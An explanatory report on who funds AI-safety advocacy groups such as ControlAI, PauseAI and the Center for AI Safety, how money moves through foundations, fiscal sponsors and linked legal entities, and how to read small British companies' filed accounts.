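# How AI-safety advocacy organisations are funded, and what public accounts and donor disclosures show

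## Who pays for AI-safety advocacy, and through which steps the money passes

AI-safety advocacy organisations try to change law, government policy and public opinion because the people who run them believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A handful of foundations and rich individuals fund most of this work. Small donors also contribute, and AI companies and their employees have recently begun to do so. To find out who funds a particular campaign and how much it spends, a reader has to combine company accounts, tax returns, donors' lists of grants and election filings, because each covers only part of the route the money takes.

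AI-safety advocacy groups do several kinds of work. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, briefed lawmakers and, by its own count, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also drafted a model law that would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a licence. PauseAI US organises protests and local groups, whose members press their representatives for a treaty against building superhuman AI until someone knows how to keep it safe. The Secure AI Project works on bills in state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute campaigns, makes grants, and pays people who produce online content about AI risk. Some advocates also spend money on elections through political committees that support or oppose candidates.

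Research groups draw on many of the same funders as campaigners, and readers easily confuse the two. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also pay for campaigns. Research groups produce papers and software, while campaigners seek to influence laws and votes. In the United States, the two also differ in legal form. A research group can usually operate as a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors deduct their gifts from taxable income but whose lobbying the law limits. Campaigners who want to avoid that limit tend to set up a 501(c)(4), a social welfare organisation that may lobby without limit and need not name its donors in public. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are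 not tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants) cannot or will not make them.

Most of the money in commonly cited totals for "AI safety" goes to work other than advocacy. Manifund, a site where people post projects and donors fund them publicly, publishes the fullest running list of funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers the whole field rather than advocacy alone. Rough estimates from 2025 put direct advocacy at 2 or 3 per cent of AI-safety giving, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent. These estimates are hard to improve much because grantmakers leave some political grants off their public lists.

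### One dollar, from donor to campaign

Money for AI-safety advocacy may start as Facebook stock. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the largest givers in the field. Their private foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation, gets its money from a for-profit company called Good Ventures LLC, according to InfluenceWatch, a funder-profiling website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. The company publishes no accounts, so outsiders can first see the money in the yearly tax return that the foundation has to file, which names its grantees.

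Good Ventures has no staff, as Stanford PACS notes in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. It works with Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose staff investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that may then make the grant, including the Good Ventures Foundation, a 501(c)(3) called Coefficient Giving Advisors, a 501(c)(4) called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and donor-advised funds. When a grant comes from a donor-advised fund, public records name the sponsoring charity as the donor. A campaign that thanks Coefficient Giving on its website may therefore appear in tax records as a grantee of Good Ventures, the action fund, or a charity with no obvious connection to AI. The donors also help govern the adviser, as Tuna chairs the boards of the two Coefficient entities that employ most of its staff, and Moskovitz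 sits on both.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In each funding round, part-time recommenders assess applications, and Tallinn then pays the grants. A copy of the fund's public grant list on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has separate columns for the donor, the organisation and the "receiving charity". The last column matters because many young projects are not legal entities, so a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that holds money for such projects) receives the grant for them. In the 2025 round, for example, $79,000 for a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network went to a charity called Ashgro. A search of tax returns for the project's name would probably miss this grant.

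A recommendation also does not guarantee a payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* that some listed grants might never happen if they proved difficult for Tallinn to finalise, and that others might be added later. Both kinds of change do occur. Manifund reports that the fund announced its 2026 main round at $64.58 million on 30 September and had cut the total to $63.13 million by mid-October. In between, it withdrew one recommendation outright, though an earlier, smaller grant to the same person had already been paid.

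A campaign records the money it receives in its own accounts. A small British company may publish little more than a balance sheet. An American nonprofit files a public annual return, Form 990, which shows its total income and spending but usually not who its donors are.

Some grant money is then regranted, meaning the recipient uses it to make grants of its own. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million from its funds. Because BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, outsiders cannot tell which funder's money went into which grants, but adding Coefficient's grants to BlueDot's will count some of the money twice. Few regranting programmes disclose as much as Manifund's, whose page *Where regrantors give* lists the amount, destination and reasoning for 331 grants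 by 22 people, worth $5.1 million in total.

### Five words that readers confuse

Most errors about campaign money come from confusing commitment, income, spending, budget and reserves. A hypothetical campaign illustrates the differences. It begins the year with $200,000 in the bank and no debts. In March a foundation commits $900,000 over three years and pays the first $300,000. Small donors give $100,000. The board budgeted $500,000 for the year, but hiring goes slowly and the campaign spends only $350,000.

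A headline could give any of five figures as the size of the campaign. The commitment, $900,000, is the total a funder has promised, regardless of when it pays. The budget, $500,000, is only a plan. Income, the amount the campaign gained during the year, was $400,000, and spending was $350,000. Reserves are what the organisation owns minus what it owes at the end of its financial year. They came to $250,000, which is the $200,000 it started with plus income minus spending.

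American accounting rules generally count a firm, unconditional promise of money as income in the year it is made. Under these rules, the same campaign reports income of $1 million and reserves of $850,000 while holding $250,000 in cash. When another $300,000 arrives the next year, it does not count as income. A sharp rise in reported income followed by a sharp fall may therefore reflect a single three-year grant.

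As in the invented example, real funding totals can include money that has not yet been paid. FAR.AI's "over $30 million" consisted of commitments made during 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces Coefficient's record of a grant to FAR.AI, dated September 2025, of $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year if the instalments are equal. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and approved agreements worth more than $750 million. It had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites.

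### The main sources and their size

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. The head of its AI grantmaking reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026 and $352 million in August alone. The description of what these sums cover includes technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and building institutions), but does not mention campaigns. Similar caveats apply to the figures in the table.

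| Source | Whose money | Latest published scale | What the figure covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351m committed in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m in 2025; $64m in 2026 | All causes, mostly AI | Manifund |
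| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | Over $75m in 2025 | All causes | Manifund |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, among others | $7.08m in 2025 | Grants to others, without its own campaigns | Manifund |
| Small donors | Individuals | No total | | |
| AI companies and their staff | Company shares and cash | Over $130m of OpenAI Foundation grants in preparation in June 2026 | "AI resilience"; no list of recipients by 1 November | Manifund |

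An outside analysis, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grantees by their recent work and assigns about $29 million of the $34.33 million total to AI, again without separating campaigners from researchers. Longview mostly advises donors and publishes few of the resulting grants. A member of its staff has given a second figure for its 2025 total, over $60 million. Longview has taken down the page that gave its target of $200 million for 2026.

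The amount in the Future of Life Institute's row looks small compared with its past funding. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. The wiki is of uneven quality, and donated cryptocurrency can sell for far less than its paper value, so that figure needs checking against the institute's accounts.

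Giving by small donors is the hardest to measure. Donations through Manifund came to $7.05 million between January and 1 November 2026, but not all of this was small giving. One professional fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has $2.77 million of grants on its account there for the same months. Small donors matter more to campaigns than the amounts they give would suggest, because an individual can give to a 501(c)(4) without the legal obstacles that stop a foundation, and loses only the tax deduction. They can also fund new organisations early. Benjamin Todd argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2024) that Open Philanthropy easily overlooked new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and that smaller donors could find them first and refer them to larger funders.

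Company money has so far gone mainly to research. The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects, on subjects such as monitoring AI agents for deception and detecting dangerous proteins.

Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, saves readers from adding all this up by hand. By November it covered $3.5 billion of AI-safety funding. *Announcing Trace* says that gaps in the data are filled with rough guesses, which are marked as estimates. People who copy a total can easily leave that label out.

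### Why so few donors, and what happens when one fails

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money. Manifund's table attributes about $566 million to the listed funders in 2025, of which $409 million, or roughly 72 per cent, is Coefficient's. The table mixes estimates with published figures, counts some money twice and leaves out smaller givers, so the share could be off by a fair margin, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion that funding is concentrated.

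The funders overlap more than a list of their names suggests. Of the $63.13 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in July 2026 that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A campaign that names Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as independent supporters may be receiving Moskovitz's money through both.

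One reason is that Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn took up the subject years before most rich people had heard of it. Another is a shortage of people who can choose grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient's AI team, says a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In practice, a few advisers therefore have much of the discretion over grants, and a campaign they overlook or dislike has few other funders to approach.

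Policy groups suffer more from this than laboratories do, because a lawmaker may discount a briefing over who funded it, while a vaccine works the same whoever paid for it. In its post, Coefficient says that conservative groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. It adds that Good Ventures declines some opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, possibly including some conservative groups. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If a campaign caps Good Ventures at half its income, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient has at times made this explicit with a matching pledge, promising a sum only if the recipient raises money from others. The post is an appeal for new donors, so its claim that their money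 can do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar deserves some discount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the Center for AI Policy, but no other large grantmaker did, and the center ran out of money in 2025. Former staff and people close to the funders disagree about why. Some blame hasty hiring and a lack of direction inside the group, while others say funders set too high a bar for advocacy.

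A much larger shock came on 11 November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a leading backer of effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and from which much early AI-safety money came. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given AI-safety projects about $32 million by August, according to an estimate based on its grants database. The fund shut down after the bankruptcy, and recipients had to return many of the gifts made in its last three months. Its website survives only as an archived copy, which may list grants that were later returned. New grantmakers, including Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started up in 2023. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of an animal-welfare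 nonprofit, says people in the movement have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The 72 per cent suggests that this has been hard to put into practice, at least in AI safety.

### The money expected from AI company listings

The next large source of gifts may be the AI companies' own shares. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion and assumed that a tenth would be paid out each year, or $37 billion. Both inputs are guesses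 about the future, and the assets are mostly shares.

Anthropic has since gone public. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and KSL gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Little of this money can be spent yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The donors' interests range from global health to animal welfare, and no published forecast estimates how much will reach AI-safety campaigns.

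Advocacy seems likely to become more dependent on the share prices of AI companies. A TNW journalist infers that if AI shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny of AI will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows stronger. So far, though, Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook. Some funders already avoid money from the AI industry, including the Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund that expected to move about $100 million in 2026 and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The money also seems likely to become harder to trace. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, and when an employee gives through one, the public record will name the provider instead of the employee.

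The funding itself has therefore become a subject of dispute. Critics say a few billionaires are shaping public policy through a network of foundations. InfluenceWatch stresses that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple and that the network had a political arm, and others add that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Supporters answer that AI companies lobby with far larger resources and a direct financial interest, and that without philanthropy hardly anyone would argue the other side to legislators. The critics are right about the concentration, which Coefficient itself concedes, but showing that a donor paid for a campaign does not show that the donor chose its positions. The supporters' comparison of resources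 does not settle whether a movement that speaks for the public should depend on two or three fortunes.

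## Finding the legal entities behind a campaign's name

To check who funds a campaign, a reader first has to find its legal entities, because accounts and tax returns belong to companies, charities and foundations, while campaigns usually go by a brand. One brand may cover several entities in different countries, and some of them may pay one another. Counting only one entity will understate the campaign's size. Adding up all their incomes may overstate it, because payments between them would be counted twice.

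### From the website to the register

The search usually starts with the privacy policy on the campaign's website, because European and British data-protection law requires it to identify whoever is responsible for visitors' data, normally a legal entity. The policy of GovAI (2026), a research centre on AI governance, names an American parent, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., and a British subsidiary with almost the same name. Donation pages also help, since a bank transfer needs a payee. The account on the donation page of PauseAI, the protest movement, belongs to Stichting PauseAI (*stichting* is Dutch for "foundation").

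The next step is to look up that name in the public registers. Companies House, the British company registrar, shows a company's number, type, officers and filed accounts for free. The Charity Commission keeps a separate register of charities in England and Wales, and Scotland has its own. The same body can appear in all three. According to Amnesty International UK's *Privacy notice*, "Amnesty International UK" is a collective name, and one of the bodies it covers is a charitable trust that is a limited company, an English charity and a Scottish charity.

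The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs an online search of tax-exempt organisations. State registers record a nonprofit corporation when it forms, which can be long before it gets its exemption. A new 501(c)(4) can start work after simply notifying the IRS, so it may be missing from the federal search until it files its first return. Dutch foundations appear in the Business Register of KVK, the chamber of commerce. A KVK extract gives the name, address and date of establishment and in most cases the directors, although officers' private addresses are generally not public, according to KVK's *Privacy statement*.

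The reader then has to confirm the match by comparing the entry with what is known about the campaign, including its officers, address, founding date and line of business. Officers are the best evidence, and an address is much weaker because thousands of small companies can rent the same one. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a commercial copy of the British register, gives a count of 3,202 companies at PauseAI UK's London address.

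### ControlAI and its lookalikes

ControlAI campaigns in Britain and abroad against the development of superintelligent AI. It has an American 501(c)(4) and a British company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and whose members promise to pay a small sum if it fails. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the British company's registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, "doing business as ControlAI". The policy leaves out the company number, so a reader needs to search Companies House for that name and take the number from the entry whose officers match ControlAI's.

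Searching Companies House for ControlAI's name turns up other companies. *CTRL AI LTD* (15994292) is a software business that dates from October 2024. Companies House lists its two directors as business consultants, and neither is Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder. The same two people are directors of a sister company, *CTRL AI GLOBAL LTD* (16082764). Control-AI Hereford Ltd (17280370) is another software company, formed in June 2026. ControlAI was already campaigning in 2023, before any of these companies existed, so none of them can be the entity that first ran the campaign.

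Commercial directories make the mistake easier. One directory's page for *CONTROL-AI HEREFORD LTD* shows three directors, a secretary and a financial history that rises from £358,000 in 2020 to £612,000 in 2025, although the company did not exist in any of those years. The page labels the people and figures as examples, meant to encourage visitors to sign up for the real data. Someone who recorded the £612,000 as ControlAI's would be using a sample figure from the wrong company's page, and the number would look plausible for a small campaign.

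Someone who knows the registered name can still pick the wrong company. Companies House's *SECURE FUTURE LTD* describes a company whose only director is a consultant living in Germany. Companies House's *BUILDING SECURE FUTURE LTD* describes an educational support company from 2005 that is limited by guarantee, as ControlAI's company is. Sharing a legal form or most of a name is not enough to establish a match.

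The German parliament's lobby register contains evidence of how ControlAI's two entities fit together. ControlAI's entry (Bundestag, 2026) gives a Washington address and lists Miotti as its lobbyist. It covers February to December 2025, probably the American entity's first months, and reports total donations of between €110,001 and €120,000. German rules require the entry to name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total. The only donor named is Secure Future Research, whose gift falls in the same range as the total.

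The British company therefore supplied all or nearly all of the American entity's donations in that period, so adding the two incomes together counts that money twice. The German entry does not show who gave the British company that money. It also reports lobbying expenditure of zero euros, but that figure covers only lobbying of the German parliament and government, not ControlAI's spending in London or Washington.

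### PauseAI and its national groups

PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, which dates from 13 February 2024 and has the trade register number 92951031. Joep Meindertsma, the movement's founder, chairs its unpaid board. The foundation has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for public-benefit bodies, which makes gifts deductible for Dutch taxpayers and requires the foundation to publish certain information on its website. Its first bookkeeping period runs to 31 December 2025, with a report due within six months. Because that period lasts more than 22 months, treating its totals as one year's figures would overstate the foundation's annual size.

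Outside the Netherlands, the name PauseAI covers what PauseAI Global's charter calls a federation. PauseAI explains that national groups typically have their own legal entities, while the international one runs the main website and social media accounts. The American group is outside this arrangement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, calls it a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs, and Joseph Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) describes its collaboration with the other chapters as only informal. PauseAI US is a Californian nonprofit corporation, number 6071248, registered on 24 January 2024, three weeks before the Dutch foundation. Donations to Stichting PauseAI do not go to PauseAI US, and the Dutch accounts will not include its budget.

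The British group's legal entity is harder to identify. PauseAI's earlier *Legal information* page listed PauseAI UK Ltd (company number 15373608), with William Baird as its director, but the current page no longer mentions it. CorpSignals describes it as an active company limited by guarantee, with one director and £557 of current assets in its last reported figures. CorpSignals warns that its numbers are rounded and may be inaccurate, but £557 is too little for a group with paid staff, even allowing for rounding.

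Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, puts its costs at around £100,000 a year. He writes that until early 2026 the group was in effect a division of PauseAI Global, which paid all of its staff costs and other expenses. The British group's spending from that period, including on the conferences it ran for Global in London and Brussels, should therefore appear in the accounts of Global's Dutch foundation. Global could fund the group only until the end of June 2026. Under the new federated model, chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI UK reports on its Manifund page that it raised about £13,000 from individual donors in two months.

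The only British entity that PauseAI has publicly listed is a company limited by guarantee. The group is not a registered charity, which Miller attributes to its political activity. It is less certain that the group now operates through PauseAI UK Ltd. Miller's job title is director, but that title does not make someone a company director, and the register copy lists only one. A donor can settle the question by checking the payee's name in the group's bank details and looking for a company with that name. Its officers should include people from the group's current leadership.

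### What each legal form allows and reveals

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, uses a third arrangement. The center is a 501(c)(3) that does research and public education, and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. They file separate returns, and grants from the charity to the action fund would appear in both. Some advocates add election committees to such a pair, as Public First Action does.

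| Legal form | Political activity | Tax relief for donors | What the public can see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British company limited by guarantee | May campaign and lobby freely, subject to election law | None | Officers and annual accounts, often without a profit and loss account; no list of donors | ControlAI |
| British charity | May campaign to support its charitable purpose, but not for a party or candidate | Gift Aid | Trustees, income and spending, with full accounts for all but the smallest; usually no full list of donors | Amnesty's charitable trust |
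| Dutch foundation with ANBI status | May campaign in pursuit of its public-benefit aim | Deductible for Dutch taxpayers | Board, policy plan, activities and yearly finances, on its own website; no list of donors | Stichting PauseAI |
| 501(c)(3) | Limited lobbying; no support for candidates | Deductible for US taxpayers | Form 990 and application for exemption; donors' names usually withheld | Center for AI Safety |
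| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying; some election work | None | Form 990; donors' names usually withheld | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |

There are ordinary reasons for a campaign to choose a 501(c)(4) or a private company, though critics sometimes treat the choice as a sign that it wants to hide its donors. Both forms allow that, but the other three mostly do too. English law does not allow a charity to exist for a political purpose. In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, reported in 1982, the court refused charitable status to a trust that Amnesty had set up, because its aims included changing the laws and policies of governments. A group whose main purpose is a new law on AI would face the same objection, so it has good reason to form an ordinary company and give up the tax relief.

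American charities can spend only limited amounts on lobbying. Elmore planned for PauseAI US to be a 501(c)(3) that makes the "h election", which means it follows a fixed spending formula instead of a vague rule against "substantial" lobbying. Under the formula, a charity may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, plus a falling percentage of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million. Only a quarter of this allowance can be spent on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. A charity that spends $500,000 a year can spend $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on appeals to the public. Protests that make no demand about particular legislation generally don't count towards the limit. A campaign that mainly gets citizens to write to Congress about bills would quickly reach the limit on public appeals. Elmore also planned a 501(c)(4),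 the PauseAI US Action Fund, alongside the charity.

The organiser who proposed PauseAI's Dutch foundation gave practical reasons for it in a discussion thread called *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*. He said that he lived in the Netherlands, that Greenpeace and other campaigns had headquarters there, and that a public-benefit foundation was exempt from tax and, unlike an association, did not need members. He expected to need several entities because the movement worked internationally, and thought they would make it easier to hire staff. This is his own account, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the structure that followed.

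### Fiscal sponsors and the "receiving charity"

Some projects have no legal entity, or have one without tax-exempt status. PauseAI US went through both stages. Elmore began as an individual organiser, living on gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction, plus a grant to her personally. Money of this kind does not appear in any organisation's accounts. She then incorporated PauseAI US, but getting its exemptions could take more than a year and a half. Meanwhile, Manifund became its fiscal sponsor, so PauseAI US could seek foundation grants under Manifund's 501(c)(3) status.

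A sponsor usually keeps a percentage of each grant as a fee. Some sponsors run the project as part of their own organisation, employing its staff and paying its bills. The project then files no tax return of its own, and its spending is merged into the sponsor's totals. Other sponsors regrant the money to a separate corporation, and their returns may list the payment. That corporation may also file a return, so the same money can appear in both.

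The "receiving charity" column in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list names sponsors of this kind. Looking up the charity instead of the project can cause other errors. A reader researching the Agent Foundations Field Network, for example, may mistake Ashgro's whole income for the network's, or list Ashgro as a funder of the projects it hosts. To avoid these errors, a reader needs to record the project, the receiving charity and the original donor separately for each grant.

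The record can also break when a project leaves its sponsor. The project's own returns begin with the money the sponsor hands over and any it raises afterwards, so a group with years of funded work can look new.

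## Reading the accounts of a small British campaign company

A reader can use a company's number to find all the accounts it has filed at Companies House. Most campaign groups are small enough to leave out the profit and loss account, which would show income and spending, and publish only a balance sheet. A balance sheet shows what the company owned and owed on a single day. Comparing two balance sheets shows roughly whether the company gained or lost money between those dates, but not how much it received or spent.

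### What a small company may leave out

British company law classes a company as small if it meets two of three limits, on turnover, total assets and staff. Stricter limits define the micro-entity, the smallest class. The government's guidance page *Micro-entities, small and dormant companies* gives the limits for small companies. *Financial and management accounts*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the limits for micro-entities and the filing deadlines.

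| | Micro-entity | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Up to £1 million | Up to £15 million |
| Total assets | Up to £500,000 | Up to £7.5 million |
| Average number of employees | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
| Profit and loss account | Need not publish | Need not publish |
| Directors' report | Need not prepare | Must prepare, need not publish |
| Audit | Usually exempt | Usually exempt |
| Public minimum | Balance sheet and any notes to it | Balance sheet and any notes to it |
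| Deadline | Nine months after the year end | Nine months after the year end |

The current money limits apply to financial years starting on or after 6 April 2025, according to Companies House's *Life of a company annual requirements*, so accounts for the calendar year 2025 still fall under the old ones. Inform Direct, a company-filing software firm, gives the old turnover limit for a micro-entity as £632,000 in its guide *Micro entity accounts questions answered*, and notes that the limit shrinks in proportion when the accounting period is shorter than a year.

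A campaign company that files micro-entity accounts may still have an income above £1 million, because it has to meet only two of the three size limits. A group with eight employees and £300,000 in the bank can raise £3 million, spend nearly all of it on advertising and qualify every year. The Companies Act also defines turnover as income from selling goods and services, so grants and gifts may not count towards the turnover limit. A company's status can lag behind its growth too. According to *Small Company Accounting*, a factsheet by the accountancy firm McLean Reid, a company must normally meet or miss the limits two years running before its status changes, except in its first year.

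Companies of either size can prepare fuller accounts for their members and publish less. Companies House's *Accounts advice for small companies* (2016) calls published accounts "filleted" when the company has removed the directors' report and the profit and loss account. Section 444 of the Companies Act 2006 permits this, as Inform Direct's *Types of limited company accounts and the details they should include* explains. Small companies may also prepare "abridged" accounts, which have less detail to begin with, if every member agrees each year. A statement on the balance sheet that the accounts were delivered under the small companies regime is usually a sign that something may be missing.

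The missing pages normally exist, because a small company must still send its statutory accounts to its members and to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. A journalist or donor can therefore ask a campaign for its full accounts, which it can supply without preparing anything new.

A missing audit report does not prove that a company's accounts went unaudited. According to *Micro-entities filing options FAQs*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a micro-entity that had an audit but filed filleted accounts need not file the auditor's report. Most small companies do claim exemption from audit, and their directors then say so on the balance sheet. That statement is better evidence than a missing report. An exemption does not reflect badly on a campaign, since an audit can cost a small group a noticeable part of a salary.

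Small companies can publish their accounts many months after the spending they cover. Accounts for the year to 31 December 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, 21 months after the earliest spending in them. A new company has 21 months from its formation to file its first accounts, so a campaign that set up its company on 10 January 2025 could wait until 10 October 2026 to publish any figures. Companies can also move their year end, and some have shortened an accounting period by a day or so to gain extra months to file. From April 2028 a company that wants to shorten its period more than once in five years will have to give a business reason, according to Companies House's *Changes to accounts*. Before comparing two sets of accounts, a reader should check that both cover twelve months.

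### The balance sheet, line by line

An invented company limited by guarantee, which campaigns on AI and lives mostly on grants, files these figures for two year ends.

| | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Debtors | £60,000 | £25,000 |
| Cash at bank | £1,000,000 | £180,000 |
| Creditors due within one year | (£670,000) | (£60,000) |
| Reserves | £400,000 | £150,000 |
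| Average number of employees | 12 | 7 |

Fixed assets are things the company will use for years. In a campaign group they are mostly laptops and furniture, and their value is a poor guide to the group's size.

Debtors are sums that others owe to the company. A rent deposit or an insurance premium paid in advance would explain a figure of £60,000. A figure of £500,000 would most likely reflect a promised grant that the company had counted as income but not yet received. A loan to a sister organisation abroad would also appear in this line.

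Cash is the balance in the bank on the last day of the year. Estimating how long a campaign can survive also requires its monthly spending, which filleted accounts omit, though people often rely on the cash figure alone. Grants arrive in large lumps, and here the balance would have been £400,000 if one payment had come a fortnight later. Micro-entity accounts do not separate cash from debtors, because their balance sheet has one line for all current assets. The £557 that a commercial copy of the register gives for PauseAI UK Ltd is a total for all current assets.

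Creditors are sums the company owes, such as unpaid bills, payroll taxes and the accountant's fee. If a group is funded by grants, creditors may also include grants received in advance, which accountants call deferred income. The company has the money but hasn't yet earned it, either because the funder attached conditions or because the grant pays for work in a later year. In the invented accounts, £600,000 of the £670,000 is a grant that arrived in December 2025 for work in 2026. The notes may split the total into categories. If they don't, a reader can only guess that a jump from £60,000 to £670,000 is too large to be a campaign's unpaid bills.

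The reserves of a company limited by guarantee are in practice the sum of its past surpluses and deficits, because it has no shareholders to put money in or take dividends out. The accounts may label them "members' funds" or "income and expenditure account". The company may not be free to spend all of its reserves, since a funder may have limited the purpose of the money.

The average number of employees is the most useful line for judging spending. The company counts its employees each month and takes the average, so twelve may mean twelve all year or a rise from eight to sixteen. A part-timer counts as one person, while contractors, volunteers and the staff of affiliates abroad are left out. If each employee costs about £60,000 including employer's taxes and pension, twelve cost £720,000. Anything from £45,000 to £90,000 each would be a reasonable assumption for a London policy group, which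 gives a range from £540,000 to £1.08 million. This is a rough minimum for the year's spending, because it leaves out rent, travel and advertising.

### What a change in reserves can show

For a company limited by guarantee, the change in reserves over a year equals income minus spending, after any tax. The invented company's reserves rose from £150,000 to £400,000, so it had a surplus of £250,000. Those two figures don't show how much it raised. It could have raised £1 million and spent £750,000, or raised £3 million and spent £2.75 million. A group that raised and spent £10 million would show no change in reserves.

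Staff numbers help to estimate the company's minimum income. If the twelve employees cost £720,000, the company must have had income of at least £970,000 to finish with a surplus of £250,000. Income could have been much higher, because a large advertising campaign may need hardly any staff. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of "probably around £1 million or more", but not "about £1 million".

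Even the surplus can depend on how the company books the December grant. Suppose the company raised £1 million during 2025, spent £750,000 and then received the £600,000 for 2026. If it books the grant as a creditor, the grant increases cash and creditors by the same amount and leaves reserves unchanged. If it books the grant as income, the full £600,000 goes into reserves.

| | Grant booked as a creditor | Grant booked as income |
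|---|---|---|
| Cash, end of 2025 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Creditors, end of 2025 | £670,000 | £70,000 |
| Reserves, end of 2025 | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Surplus for 2025 | £250,000 | £850,000 |
| Reserves, end of 2026, after spending £900,000 and raising nothing | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Deficit for 2026 | £300,000 | £900,000 |

The company did the same things with the same money in both columns, but one makes it look like a steady group with a modest deficit in 2026, and the other like a group that boomed and then collapsed. The difference disappears by the end of 2026, so accounts covering several years are less misleading than those for any single year.

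Under British accounting standards, the terms of a grant generally determine whether the company records it as income or among its creditors. The money usually stays among the creditors while a condition of the grant is unmet. Micro-entities follow a simpler standard than other small companies, so a group that outgrows the category may change its treatment of grants in the same year. Accounts show the previous year's figures beside the current ones. If the 2024 column in the 2025 accounts differs from the 2024 accounts as originally filed, the company has restated its figures, and the reader should use the restated ones.

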